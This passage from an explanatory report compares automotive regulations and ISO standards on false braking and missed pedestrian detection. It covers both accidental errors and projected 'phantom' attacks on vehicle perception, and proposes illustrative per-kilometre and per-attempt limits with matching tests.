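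The UN regulation covers a wider range of false reactions. It includes a test similar to driving between two parked vehicles, as well as scenes on curved roads and during turns. A curved-road scene can test the kind of situation that was one of Honda's main worries, a parked car on the outside of a bend. Porsche suggested adding the UN scenes to the American standard. NHTSA agreed that they were relevant to real roads but kept its own two tests.

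Adding those scenes to FMVSS 127 would make it harder for a car that brakes at every doubtful object to pass. It would do little against deliberate phantoms, because a bend with a parked car is still ordinary traffic and an attacker would look for a scene the standard doesn't test.

### Which standards cover an attack?

ISO 21448, an international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise when a working system interprets its surroundings incorrectly. For example, a car might stop because a restaurant's sign looks like a stop sign, even though no part has failed and nobody has attacked the car. The standard covers missed detections for the same reason. A different standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards from faults, such as a broken radar.

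If someone inserts a stop sign into an advertisement to make the car stop, the car may react in exactly the same way, but the cause is now an attack. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, which fall under ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. Under it, manufacturers and suppliers identify possible attacks, estimate how harmful and how feasible each one is, and decide how to treat the risk. One of the standard's methods rates feasibility by the time, expertise, knowledge of the vehicle, opportunity and equipment an attacker needs. A projected pedestrian would rate as quite feasible, since it takes a cheap projector and little expertise.

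UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a legal condition for approving new vehicles in countries that apply it. Manufacturers must assess the risks to each vehicle type, and an approval authority checks both the assessment and the company's system for managing cybersecurity. The regulation's list of threats includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, such as by using a magnet to disturb a gearbox sensor. Projecting an image to cause false braking also fits this description. But the magnet example involves tampering with the car itself, and a manufacturer might pay less attention to attacks that don't require touching the car. The regulation sets no limit on how often a phantom object may trigger braking.

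ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It adds guidance on errors in AI components, including errors caused by training data. This guidance is relevant to a detector that never learned to tell a projected person from a real one. A manufacturer would still need the analysis in ISO/SAE 21434 for the attack itself.

All these ISO documents mainly describe how to analyse and reduce risks, and they do not set a maximum number of false stops or missed pedestrians. A company can follow them carefully and still choose the wrong balance between the two, especially if different teams handle safety and cybersecurity. The safety team might lower the braking threshold to detect more pedestrians without knowing that this makes it easier for an attacker with a projector to trigger false braking. The cybersecurity team might add an authenticity check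 that rejects projected images but sometimes also rejects a real person.

In the United States, FMVSS 127 does not require a test of false braking induced by an attack. NHTSA warns that a car with excessive false activations may have a safety defect, and it can investigate such a car even if the car passes every test in the standard. NHTSA does not mention attacks in this warning, so it is uncertain how the agency would treat a car that rarely brakes falsely in ordinary traffic but stops for almost any projected image of a pedestrian.

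### An example with limits for both errors

Requirements that cover both accidents and attacks need a limit for each error in each situation. The table gives an example for a driverless car that travels at up to 50 km/h. The figures are illustrative and do not come from any regulation.

| Error | Limit | Attacker | Test | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental false braking | One needless braking above 0.25 g per 100,000 km | None | 300,000 km of normal driving without one | Planner |
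| Accidental missed detection | One failure to detect a person in the car's path in time per 10 million km | None | 30 million km of recordings without a failure | Perception |
| Induced false braking | Braking above 3 m/s² for a phantom 40 m ahead in at most 5% of attempts | Roadside access, $1,000 of equipment, and a car of the same model for practice | Testers search for 20 days, then repeat their best attack 60 times without success | Planner |
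| Induced missed detection | Collision with a pedestrian dummy 40 m ahead in at most 1% of attempts | The same, able to deceive any one type of sensor | Testers search for 20 days, then repeat their best attack 300 times without a collision | Perception |

The test sizes follow from the same $3/n$ rule as in the GhostBusters example, under which 60 attempts without a success support a limit of 5%, and 300 support a limit of 1%. Recording 30 million kilometres would be expensive, so a manufacturer might test separate sensor systems on less data, as Mobileye and BMW propose. It would then have to show how often those systems fail together.

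The planner is responsible for false braking because a false object does harm only if the car reacts to it, but the planner cannot meet the limit alone. If it brakes hard for one in every 1,000 false objects, perception may pass on no more than one false object per 100 kilometres. Perception is responsible for missed detections because the planner cannot brake for a person whom perception has not reported. If perception detects the person in time and the car still fails to brake, as the end-to-end models in earlier tests often did, the planner needs its own limit on such failures.

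A car can meet the limit on induced false braking without recognising the phantom. At 50 km/h, with a braking delay of 0.3 seconds, it needs about 36 metres to stop at 3 m/s². It can therefore stop for a real person 40 metres ahead, but can wait only about a quarter of a second for more evidence before braking. The limit could not apply to a phantom that appears 15 metres away, because the car has no time to wait. For those cases, a regulator could limit how long the car stays stopped, for example by requiring a remote operator to respond within 30 seconds.

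A rate per kilometre suits accidental errors because they depend mainly on how far cars drive and in what conditions. A fleet that drives twice as far on similar roads will meet about twice as many confusing shadows. The number of attacks, however, depends on what people decide to do. Suppose a phantom stops a certain car in 90% of attempts. If someone tries it once in 100 million kilometres, the car makes 0.9 false stops over that distance, well within a limit of one per 100,000 kilometres. If a video then makes the attack popular and people try it once every 50,000 kilometres, the same car makes 1.8 false stops per 100,000 kilometres and exceeds the limit.

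For attacks, the limit therefore applies to each attempt by an attacker with stated resources. The $1,000 budget covers the projectors and mirror tiles in the published experiments, and a regulator would have to revise it as equipment became cheaper. Testers also need to be free to search for new attacks, since engineers could otherwise prepare the car for a known list, as ASC warned about the steel plate. Even under the 5% limit, a phantom can have up to a 40% chance of making at least one of ten passing cars brake hard.

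The 1% limit for induced missed detections is only five times stricter than the 5% limit for phantoms, although hitting a pedestrian was 100 times as bad as a needless stop in the earlier examples. A limit 100 times stricter would be 0.05% and would take 6,000 successful runs to demonstrate. Testers could do some of these runs in simulation if they had checked the simulation against real attacks.

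All four tests must use the same software and settings. Otherwise, a manufacturer could use a strict threshold to pass the tests for false braking and a cautious one to pass the tests for missed detections, then sell a car that would fail half of them.
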